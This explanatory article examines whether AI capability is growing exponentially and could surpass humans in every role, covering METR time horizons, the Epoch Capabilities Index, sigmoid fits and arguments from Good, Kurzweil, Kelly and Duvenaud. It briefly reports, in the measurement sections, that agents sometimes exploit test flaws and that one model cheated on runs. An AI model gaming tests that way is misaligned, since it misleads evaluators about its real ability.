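# Will AI keep improving exponentially, and could it become better than any human at human roles?

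## What does the argument claim, and where does it come from?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks people need thought to do, such as translating a letter, writing a program or diagnosing a disease. Some measures of what AI can do have doubled every few months for years. Many people infer from this that AI will soon outperform every human in every role, whether mathematician, nurse or friend. The mathematician I. J. Good published a forerunner of this argument in 1965, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later connected it to exponential curves. The argument combines a claim about how fast AI improves with a claim about what human roles consist of, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

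### The systems behind the curves

Most of the AI systems in this debate are built around a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. The model uses a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. A training procedure adjusts these connections to make the model's mistakes rarer, so nobody writes the rules for its answers by hand.

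Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. Developers feed the network a vast collection of text, and often images and sound. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a model with broad knowledge that isn't specialised for any particular task. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts a task, and software rewards the outputs the developers want and penalises the others. The reward may be based on human ratings or, in mathematics and programming, on an automatic check of the answer.

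A reasoning model is a language model trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem in text before answering, so it can use more computation on harder questions. An agent is a model with software that lets it take many steps towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Most of the curves in this debate are based on some kind of benchmark. The scores need careful reading because current systems excel on difficult benchmarks but still fail at some basic tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls such systems "jagged".

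### Four premises and a conclusion

Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. AI capability has grown exponentially on some measure.
2. The growth will last long enough to carry AI past the human level.
3. The measure tracks the ability to fill human roles.
4. No role has a ceiling at the human level.

Therefore AI will surpass every human in every role.

Of the four premises, past exponential growth is the easiest to document. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates how long a software task can be, in human working time, before AI agents fail at it more than half the time. That length has been doubling every few months. The other three premises go beyond the data. One is a forecast, one is a claim about what a test measures, and one is a claim about human roles.

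Exponential growth adds speed, so it supports the "soon" in the popular version of the claim. But a quantity that grows by a steady amount each year will also pass any fixed level eventually, if nothing stops it. Whether AI ever becomes better than any human at human roles depends on how long the growth lasts, what the measure captures and whether there is a ceiling.

Some simple tasks have a ceiling that humans already reach. Two careful adults playing noughts and crosses will always draw, and no machine can do better than draw against them. Few human roles are that simple, but a role might also have a ceiling because part of what people want is for a human to fill it.

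In *From AGI to ASI*, a study largely from Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) say they think AI's general intelligence is unlikely to stop improving at or near the human level, at least for large groups of AI systems working together. They point to advantages that grow with computing power: software can run faster, hold more in working memory, copy itself exactly and share what one copy has learned with all the others. This is a good argument against a natural stopping point for problem-solving, but it doesn't settle whether AI could become better than any human in a role such as friend or parent, where speed and copying may matter little.

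### Four shapes of growth

Growth is linear when a quantity gains the same amount in each period. It is exponential when the quantity grows by the same factor in each period, so its doubling time is constant. On a logarithmic scale, where equal steps stand for equal multiplications, exponential growth appears as a straight line. In superexponential growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking. A sigmoid, or S-curve, rises almost exponentially at first, slows after a midpoint and levels off at a ceiling.

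In the table below, all four quantities start at 1 and reach about 2 after one period. The linear one gains 1 each period, and the exponential one doubles. The superexponential one doubles, then triples, then quadruples, and so on. The sigmoid one has a ceiling of 100.

| Periods elapsed | Linear | Exponential | Superexponential | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
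| 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 120 | 13.9 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 5,040 | 39 |
| 8 | 9 | 256 | 362,880 | 72 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 39,916,800 | 91 |

After three periods the exponential is at 8 and the sigmoid at 7.5, a gap that any noise in the measurements would hide. After ten periods they differ by a factor of eleven. Someone who has only the first few rows cannot tell which curve they are on, and is even less able to tell where the ceiling is. METR gives this as one reason for not fitting an S-curve to its own data in the notes to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, because the data show no slowdown yet and tiny differences between data points would produce very different ceilings.

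Some superexponential curves reach infinity in a finite time. If the first doubling takes a year, the second six months, the third three months, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. Mathematicians call this kind of growth hyperbolic, and they call the point where the quantity becomes infinite a singularity. Nothing physical can follow such a curve to the end. Genewein and colleagues note that friction and limits normally slow the growth long before that, which produces an S-curve instead.

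Doubling times convert into yearly growth by a short calculation: divide the length of a year by the doubling time to get the number of doublings, then raise 2 to that power. A doubling time of seven months gives 12 ÷ 7, or about 1.7 doublings a year, and 2 to the power 1.7 is about 3.3. A doubling time of 89 days gives 365 ÷ 89, or 4.1 doublings, and hence roughly 17-fold growth a year. Both doubling times come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the longer one for the trend since 2019 and the shorter one for the trend since 2024. (The exact figure for the longer period is 196 days, which METR rounds to seven months. Without the rounding, the growth is about 3.6-fold a year.)

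The difference between 3.3 and 17 compounds quickly. If an AI can just manage a one-hour task, five years at the slower rate would bring it to tasks of about 380 hours, or nine to ten working weeks. Five years at the faster rate would bring it to tasks of about 1.5 million hours, which is more than 700 years of full-time work for one person. The choice of which years to fit thus changes the five-year forecast by a factor of nearly 4,000. It is also hard to say what a single 700-year task would be, or how anyone would test an AI on it.

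### Better than whom, and at what?

"Better than humans" is ambiguous, and arguments about AI often slide from one meaning to another without notice.

The lowest standard is the average person. Genewein and colleagues use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. This is a reasonable bar for everyday tasks but a very low one for specialised work, since the median adult cannot read an X-ray or draft a contract. An AI could do the work of every profession better than the average person and still do it worse than everyone in that profession.

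A much higher standard is the best person at a given task. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, met that standard only in Go. Genewein and colleagues reserve "artificial superintelligence" for a system that exceeds what large groups of experts can do on virtually all tasks. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. To qualify, an AI must reliably beat them, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time.

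The argument concludes that AI could become better than any person in a role. A task is a bounded piece of work with a result, while a role is a continuing position with duties, relationships and responsibility. Diagnosing a patient, for example, is a task. Being a family doctor includes many such tasks, but also knowing the patient for ten years, noticing what the patient leaves out, deciding when to break a rule and answering for the decision. If a role is only a bundle of tasks, then an AI that is better than any person at every task is also better at the role. If a role is more than that, the step from tasks to roles needs a separate argument.

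METR similarly limits what it claims from its own results. An AI that could handle eight-hour tasks would not necessarily be able to automate all jobs, for three reasons. The human times come from people with about as little context as a new hire, and an experienced employee would be faster. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are also self-contained and have results that a program can score, while most jobs involve other people and kinds of success that no program can measure.

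The conclusion also contains the word "every" twice, so a single exception would make it false. A weaker claim, that AI will do better than most practitioners in most roles, could be true despite many exceptions and would still describe an enormous change. People often present evidence for the weaker claim as evidence for the stronger one.

### From Good to Duvenaud

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. This "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind, and people would never need to invent anything after the first such machine.

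That last sentence is often quoted without its ending, the condition that the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted it in full in a 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, which did not happen. His 1965 paper opens by stating that human survival depends on building one early. By 1998, according to the New Statesman (2023), Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines.

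Good starts from a machine that already surpasses people and asks what would follow. Kurzweil added the trend line, arguing that the history of technology leads to such a machine on a predictable schedule. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. On a logarithmic scale the points curved upwards, which means that growth was faster than exponential. Kurzweil called it "double" exponential. Computer speed for a given cost had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time of writing.

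Kurzweil accepted that each method of computing eventually reaches a limit, and he expected the steady shrinking of transistors to end by 2019 at the latest. But he argued that when one method is exhausted, another takes over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes, so overall growth continues. On this view, a long exponential is a series of S-curves, one for each method. He attributed this growth to feedback, in which each generation of technology helps to build the next and success attracts more resources.

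Kurzweil argues that people fail to see this coming because a short stretch of an exponential looks straight, so they project the current pace forward. He illustrated this with the story of the inventor of chess, who asks an emperor for one grain of rice on the first square, two on the second, four on the third and so on. Halfway through the board, the inventor has about 4 billion grains, the yield of one large field. By the last square, the total is 18 million trillion. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil has repeatedly predicted that AI will be able to do everything that any human can do by 2029.

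The 2001 curve shows the price of computation, however, while Kurzweil's conclusion is about intelligence. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) attacked that step, reporting that he had asked many AI experts for evidence that intelligence itself was growing exponentially and found none. He saw exponential growth in the inputs but not in the outputs. Kurzweil came close to agreeing in his reply. He wrote that AI advances by levels and that each new level takes exponentially more computation and complexity, so exponential growth in effort adds levels at a linear pace. He was still comfortable with 2029 because not many levels remained.

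METR has since measured one output, task length, that does double at regular intervals, so Kelly's flat denial is out of date. The measurements don't refute Kurzweil's picture of levels. If each doubling of task length counts as one level, then exponential growth in hours and linear growth in levels describe the same progress. Which of them to call "capability" depends on what people want the measure for.

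Kelly's deeper objection was that intelligence is not a single dimension, so animals, people and machines can't be ranked on one scale, and "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human can match, and a calculator outdoes everyone at arithmetic. Kelly expected AI to produce many kinds of mind, each strong in some respects and weak in others, because no design can be best at everything. He observed that machines as a class have long outdone human bodies at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does physically.

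The jaggedness of current models fits this description well. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, pointed out that this doesn't rule out a system that is better across the board. Playing center field in baseball takes several separate skills, including running, throwing and hitting, and every major-league center fielder is better than an ordinary person at all of them. Machines could likewise overtake people on one dimension after another, according to the reply, with no single moment of crossing. A reader noted in the comments that the analogy is weaker for intelligence, because people know the component skills of center fielding but have no comparably good list for intelligence. They may not have one for being a friend or a leader either.

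Good wrote about intellectual activities, and most later versions of the argument kept to them. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, extended the claim to the rest of life in a Guardian essay in May 2025. In *Will AI make us obsolete?*, Duvenaud (2025) wrote that developers are on track to build better replacements for people "in almost every role we play", as workers, decision-makers, artists, creators, friends and romantic companions. Duvenaud argues that this will happen by default if AI and robotics keep improving, with competition driving the replacement and no need for a rogue machine or a plot. According to *Are humans becoming obsolete?*, a summary by the university's Schwartz Reisman Institute, the essay cites studies in which people could not tell AI-written content from human work, and others in which AI doctors got higher ratings for bedside manner.

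Duvenaud's version assumes only that AI will keep improving in all areas, perhaps with delays, not that it will improve exponentially. The word "almost" also allows for exceptions. But his version depends more heavily on the idea that a machine can be better than a person at being a good artist, friend or partner.

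## How is AI capability measured over time, and what do the curves show?

To show that AI capability has grown exponentially, researchers need a scale that can measure both a 2019 model and a 2026 model. Ordinary benchmark scores don't provide one. They are percentages capped at 100%, so they can't keep doubling, and nearly every older model scores close to zero on a test that is hard for today's models. When the best models get almost everything right, researchers call the benchmark saturated and move to a harder one. Scores on the two tests aren't directly comparable, because 30% on the new test may take more ability than 95% on the old one.

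Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) noted in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that benchmarks saturate faster and faster. They also pointed out that some benchmark makers throw out every question the best current models can answer, so models start with low scores and look further behind people than they are.

### Task length as a common scale

Kwa and colleagues at METR rated each task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. Sixty-six of their 170 tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a script, take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. Most of the others take between a minute and 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

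Professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, then made more than 800 timed attempts at the tasks, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt raises less than it would an ordinary average. The researchers had no usable human time for 21 tasks, so they estimated it themselves.

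Each AI agent attempted each task about eight times, and a program scored the results, which the researchers converted into successes and failures. Agents usually manage the short tasks and fail the long ones, with a gradual decline in between. Kwa and colleagues described that decline with a logistic curve:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

p is the probability that the agent succeeds, and t is how long the task takes a person. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability and equals one half when x is 0. Since x is 0 when t equals h, h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. A computer searches for the h and β that best match the agent's record.

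Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, can serve as a worked example. METR first put its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, or 289 minutes, and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. For σ(x) to equal 0.8, x must be the natural logarithm of 4, which is about 1.39. The natural logarithms of 289 and 27 differ by about 2.37. Dividing the natural logarithm of 4 by that difference gives a β of about 0.58.

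Given h and β, the curve predicts the success rate at any task length, such as about 71% on a one-hour task and 43% on an eight-hour task. Each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third. The curve also implies a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, but that figure means very little. Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's lead authors, explained in a later note for METR that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, almost none of them faulty.

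The 80% horizon has a milder version of this problem. A curve with only two adjustable numbers can't fit short and long tasks separately, so getting better at very long tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon. In the original paper, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, while for Opus 4.5 the 80% horizon was nearly eleven times shorter.

### From two seconds to sixteen hours

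The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds, and its 2025 reasoning model o3 had one of about 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, over that period, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate.

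The slope of this line is more reliable than any single point on it. Two tasks that take a person an hour can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI. If the sample happens to contain too many easy ones, every model's horizon comes out too high, but the slope changes little. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by carrying the uncertainty about human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, while counting the failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. Stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested and could change the doubling time too.

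In January 2026 METR enlarged its test set to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The doubling time since 2019 stayed the same, but the one since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the one since 2024 from 109 to 89. Part of this apparent speed-up came from the change in tasks. The estimated horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper even though the models were the same. METR concluded that the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

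The table lists selected 50% horizons. The first five rows are January 2026 estimates on the larger task set, which is why Opus 4.5 has a higher figure here than in the worked example. METR added the last two models later, and in March it corrected a fitting mistake that affected its measurements, so small differences between rows are not meaningful.

| Model | Year | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
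|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

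### How the tasks ran out

The intervals in the last two rows are wide because METR had too few tasks that these models fail. To find the task length at which an agent's success rate drops to one half, researchers need tasks both shorter and longer than that length. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explained that the task set could no longer put a firm upper limit on this length for Opus 4.6. Even the enlarged set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and people had completed just five of those under timed conditions, so the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. If those estimates are systematically too high or too low, the recent trend is wrong too.

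Critics had complained for some time that there was too little data. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the original task set, counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range the leading models moved through in 2025. More long tasks would help, but people have to do them first. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than a million dollars.

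When METR added Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. At the time, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a figure. The limits of the tasks only partly explain these gaps. Each evaluation also takes at least one to two weeks, partly because reviewers have to check whether the agent got its score by exploiting a flaw in the test. METR has limited staff and doesn't promise to cover every release, so a model missing from the chart may well be stronger than those on it.

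The cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus thought the alarm about a broken chart was overdone. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he pointed out that the tasks had run out only at the 50% success level, and that anyone who demanded 80% or 95% would still have plenty of room to measure progress. He is right for now. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of about four hours, and the set has many tasks around that length. But going from 4 hours to 16 takes two doublings, or about six months at the pace since 2024.

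On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), which presented new evaluations of public models on capabilities relevant to AI research and concluded that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that called for judgement. For example, METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

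These weak results matter for the choice of scale. A program can check whether code runs, but an expert has to judge whether an evaluation is worth having. As models reach top scores on the tasks that software can grade, measurement depends increasingly on human opinion, which is slower and more expensive to collect, and people don't always agree.

### What a time horizon does not mean

The hours in an AI's 16-hour horizon refer to how long the work takes a human. The most common misreading is that the AI works on its own for 16 hours. METR notes that when agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people, partly because they often write the code in one go.

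A model with a two-hour horizon may succeed every time at some two-hour tasks and fail every time at others. GPT-5's horizon was originally about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Part of its apparent unreliability is therefore a fixed pattern of strengths and gaps. A user who knows which tasks it can do reliably can get far more out of it than a 50% success rate suggests.

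A long task also has to be a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could solve them in parallel. METR means something like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

The interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. In a note for METR, Kwa had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5, and saw little point in caring whether one model is 10% ahead of another. A manager also can't hand AI every task shorter than its horizon, because some work is worth automating only at 98% reliability or better. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the share of work that AI can take over. An agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure will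 take longer to fix.

The human times depend on who does the tasks. When Kwa and colleagues had outside contractors fix some problems in METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The agents' success rates were in line with the contractors' times but lower than the staff's times would predict. An eight-hour horizon based on contractors' times could be an hour or less based on the staff's. Kwa and colleagues also found that agents succeeded less often on "messier" tasks, which have less structure and feedback, though success on these rose at a similar rate.

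Very long time horizons are hard to define as well as to measure. Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon would match a person who gets regular feedback from a manager or one who works entirely alone. There is no right answer, because the original set had no tasks with a back-and-forth between agent and human. Kwa still defends the slope of the long-run trend and its use for estimating when AI will reach tasks that take a person one working month. For that estimate, it hardly matters whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds.

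### Beyond software

The results above all concern software and research tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) calculates horizons from published scores on nine existing benchmarks with known or estimated human times. Where only a model's overall percentage was available, it assumes the average slope from METR's own tasks and finds the horizon that would produce that percentage. This shortcut can be far off, so the individual results are rough.

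Horizons for science questions, mathematics contests and programming clustered at 50 to 200 minutes or more and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate, about two years behind. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled much more slowly, around every 20 months. METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

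The growth rates described as "exponential everywhere" vary widely, however. A three-month doubling time means 16-fold growth in a year, while a 20-month one means about 1.5-fold, so two skills that started level would be more than a factor of ten apart after twelve months. Current levels also differ enormously. Kwa estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes.

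The time-horizon measure doesn't work for some tasks. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but this reflects the questions more than the model's ability, since answering a question about an hour-long film may require only a few moments of it. METR left such benchmarks out of its main comparison. Price was also a poor measure of difficulty for freelance programming jobs, because it didn't predict whether OpenAI's o1 would succeed at them.

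The benchmarks also cover domains unevenly. Researchers build them where tests are easy to run and score, and perhaps where they expect progress soon. METR points out that the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and that these benchmarks mostly leave out the key skills of both. This leaves a large gap in the evidence for any claim about every human role.

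### Many benchmarks on one scale

Another way around saturation is to combine scores from many benchmarks into one number for each model, as the research organisation Epoch AI does in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index uses item response theory, a set of statistical methods that examiners developed to compare people who had sat different tests. These methods estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together, based on who got which questions right. The chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between ability and difficulty. The ECI treats AI models as the test-takers and whole benchmarks as the questions.

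This links even models that share no benchmark. Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy test and model B scores 90%. On a harder test, B scores 10% and a newer model C scores 50%. Odds of 90 to 10 are nine times even odds, so B's odds of answering correctly are nine times A's on the easy test, and C's are nine times B's on the harder one. If both tests separate strong from weak models equally sharply, C is two such steps ahead of A, though they never took the same test. With dozens of models and benchmarks, these overlaps form a chain from the oldest models to the newest, which holds even when a benchmark becomes too easy to distinguish the newest models.

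The time horizon is related to this method. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) explain in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR ties a task's difficulty to how long it takes humans, which gives the result a unit anyone can understand. The ECI isn't tied to an outside measure like this. That lets it combine very different benchmarks, but its scores are useful only for comparing models. For example, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from November 2025, a score of 154, with an interval from about 152 to 158.

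Nguyen and Fithian also checked how well the time a task takes humans measures its difficulty for AI. They reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and estimated the relationship from the data, whereas METR had assumed a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The line was nearly straight except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Equal steps on the chart are therefore not always equal steps in ability. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon, for example, is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

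The two measures show broadly the same direction and timing of change. According to Naam, each doubling of the 80% horizon came with a rise of about five ECI points among the models in METR's sample, so a steady climb in the index corresponds to exponential growth in task length. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, and that growth in time horizons sped up by 40% that October, roughly when reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that the measures that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers and developers can train directly for success. Progress on skills that are harder to check may not have sped up at all.

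## Is the growth really exponential?

METR's time horizons, which measure the length of software tasks AI can complete, have grown roughly exponentially since 2019. The same progress is nearly a straight line on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Both descriptions are right because the two measures use different units. "AI is improving exponentially" is true of the length of software tasks, but it has no definite meaning for capability in general. The choice of scale matters much less to whether the growth will level off.

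### One trend on two scales

According to Epoch AI, when the index launched, a gain of five points went with roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. Naam found much the same rate for the 80% horizon in November 2026. At that rate, if a model has an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a model five points above it should have a horizon of 30 minutes, and models 10, 15 and 20 points above it should have horizons of one, two and four hours. Each step is five points, but the first adds 15 minutes and the last adds two hours.

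Epoch AI intends its index, the ECI, to be linear, so that going from 100 to 110 is as impressive as going from 140 to 150. But it warns that other things people care about may not rise linearly with the ECI. Reactions to a new model can depend on which chart people look at. Mythos Preview was too capable for METR's tasks to measure well but, as Marcus pointed out, it was close to the trend on the ECI.

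Asking whether the ECI itself grows exponentially makes no sense, because percentage changes in a score are meaningful only on a scale with a true zero. Epoch AI chose the scale for convenience, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, a rise of 15%. If it had set them at 30 and 50, the same improvement would have been a rise of 67%. Celsius has the same problem, since 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10.

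### Do scores have a growth rate at all?

A deeper objection is that benchmark scores only rank models. If one model answers 40% of the questions and another 60%, the second is better at that test, but nobody knows whether the last 20 points took more ability than the first 40. Stretching or squeezing any part of the scale would describe the results just as well if the models stayed in the same order, but it would change the distances between them, and the growth rate depends on those distances. The ECI has definite distances only because Epoch AI assumes that scores on every benchmark rise with ability along the same kind of S-shaped curve. A different curve would change the distances but leave the order much the same.

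METR measures tasks by how long they take humans, a scale with a true zero and equal units. Kwa and colleagues proposed this because the real-world meaning of benchmark scores was unclear. In a later note for METR (2026), Kwa describes the time horizon in terms of "serial human labor", meaning work that has to happen one step after another. Eight hours of such work is twice as much as four, and an employer pays about twice as much for it. It is therefore meaningful to describe the length of work AI can take over as growing exponentially.

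Hours work less well as a measure of ability. Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, and Opus 4.6, released about three months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours. If capability were proportional to hours, those three months would have added more capability than the entire history of AI before them, and few people would describe the update that way.

The time people need also rises steeply as tasks get harder. A multiplication question takes a second and a research problem can take a year, but the mathematician who solves it isn't millions of times better at mathematics than a child who knows the times tables. Part of the exponential growth may therefore come from how human working time increases with difficulty, rather than from AI itself.

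So neither scale is more correct than the other, but the choice matters less than it seems to for the argument about overtaking humans. The date when AI reaches a given level, such as being able to do a month-long project, is the same on either scale. A stall would also show up on both charts, because new models would stop beating old ones.

### A sigmoid that failed within months

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data support a coming plateau about as well as they support continued exponential growth. The three researchers, from the University of Pennsylvania, took the original time horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and fitted a single sigmoid:

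h = γ · σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here h is the time horizon, d is the model's release date, and σ is the same S-shaped function that METR uses for success rates. The ceiling is γ, while δ₁ and δ₂ set the steepness and the date of the midpoint. METR had reported that a fit of this kind put the midpoint far in the future. The fit by Ge and colleagues put it on 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper, which would mean that the steepest growth was already over.

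This claim is easy to test. At the midpoint, σ is one half, so the ceiling is twice the horizon on that date. On the task set that Ge and colleagues used, METR estimated a horizon of 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. The horizon at the midpoint was therefore about 100 minutes, so the ceiling is about 200 minutes, or 3 hours 20 minutes.

Opus 4.5 was already above that, at 289 minutes on the same tasks. METR had added it to its chart in December 2025, seven weeks before the paper's date, but the paper's fit ends with the model before Opus 4.5. This one estimate is weak evidence, though, because its interval starts at 110 minutes.

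METR measured later models on an enlarged task set. Switching to that set had raised GPT-5's time horizon by 55%, the largest increase for any model. Raising the sigmoid's ceiling by the same 55%, a generous adjustment, puts it at about 310 minutes.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Sigmoid's ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (original tasks) | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 21 hours | about 3.3 hours |
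| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | about 5.2 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | about 5.2 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | about 5.2 hours |

All four estimates are above the ceiling, and the last three are at least twice as high. But only Mythos Preview's interval lies entirely above it. The least reliable estimate is for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from June 2026. METR (2026) does not consider this estimate robust, because it depends heavily on how to score the runs in which the model cheated. Smaller modelling choices matter too, but not enough to make the sigmoid fit. The correction that METR (2026) made in March lowered recent horizons by up to 20%.

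*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay from May 2026, made the same point by adding the next model released to the researchers' chart, where it landed above their curve. The measurements rule out both the single sigmoid with its midpoint in June 2025 and the claim that the slowdown had already begun. Growth may still level off later, and several S-curves together may have produced the growth so far.

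### Several S-curves in a row

The second model in the paper by Ge and colleagues is more interesting. It treats reasoning as a separate technology that multiplies what the underlying language model can do:

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

The base capability b depends on factors such as model size and training data, and r is the quality of the model's reasoning. For a model without reasoning training, r is zero, so the bracket equals 1. Ge and colleagues multiply the two because reasoning is useless without a strong base model. When they used a sigmoid for each, the base curve's midpoint fell on 21 November 2024 and the reasoning curve's on 6 June 2026. In their account, base models levelled off when larger training runs became too expensive, and reasoning then kept overall growth going.

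They also tried the same model with exponentials and with splines, which are flexible curves made of polynomial pieces. The table gives the mean squared error of each fit. Its square root is roughly the typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, sigmoids | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
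| Base × reasoning, splines | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The single sigmoid has by far the smallest error, even though it is the curve that failed. One reason its error is so small is that Ge and colleagues measured the errors on the same data they used to fit the curves, so a curve that follows the noise gets a lower error. They say they could not avoid this with only 15 models.

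METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts the same for GPT-2 as for GPT-5. The table measures errors in minutes, which the single sigmoid, unlike METR's line, is fitted to minimise. A curve that gave GPT-2 five minutes instead of two seconds would be wrong by a factor of 150, but its mean squared error would rise by less than 2. In practice, the curves' ranking depends on how well they fit the last few models.

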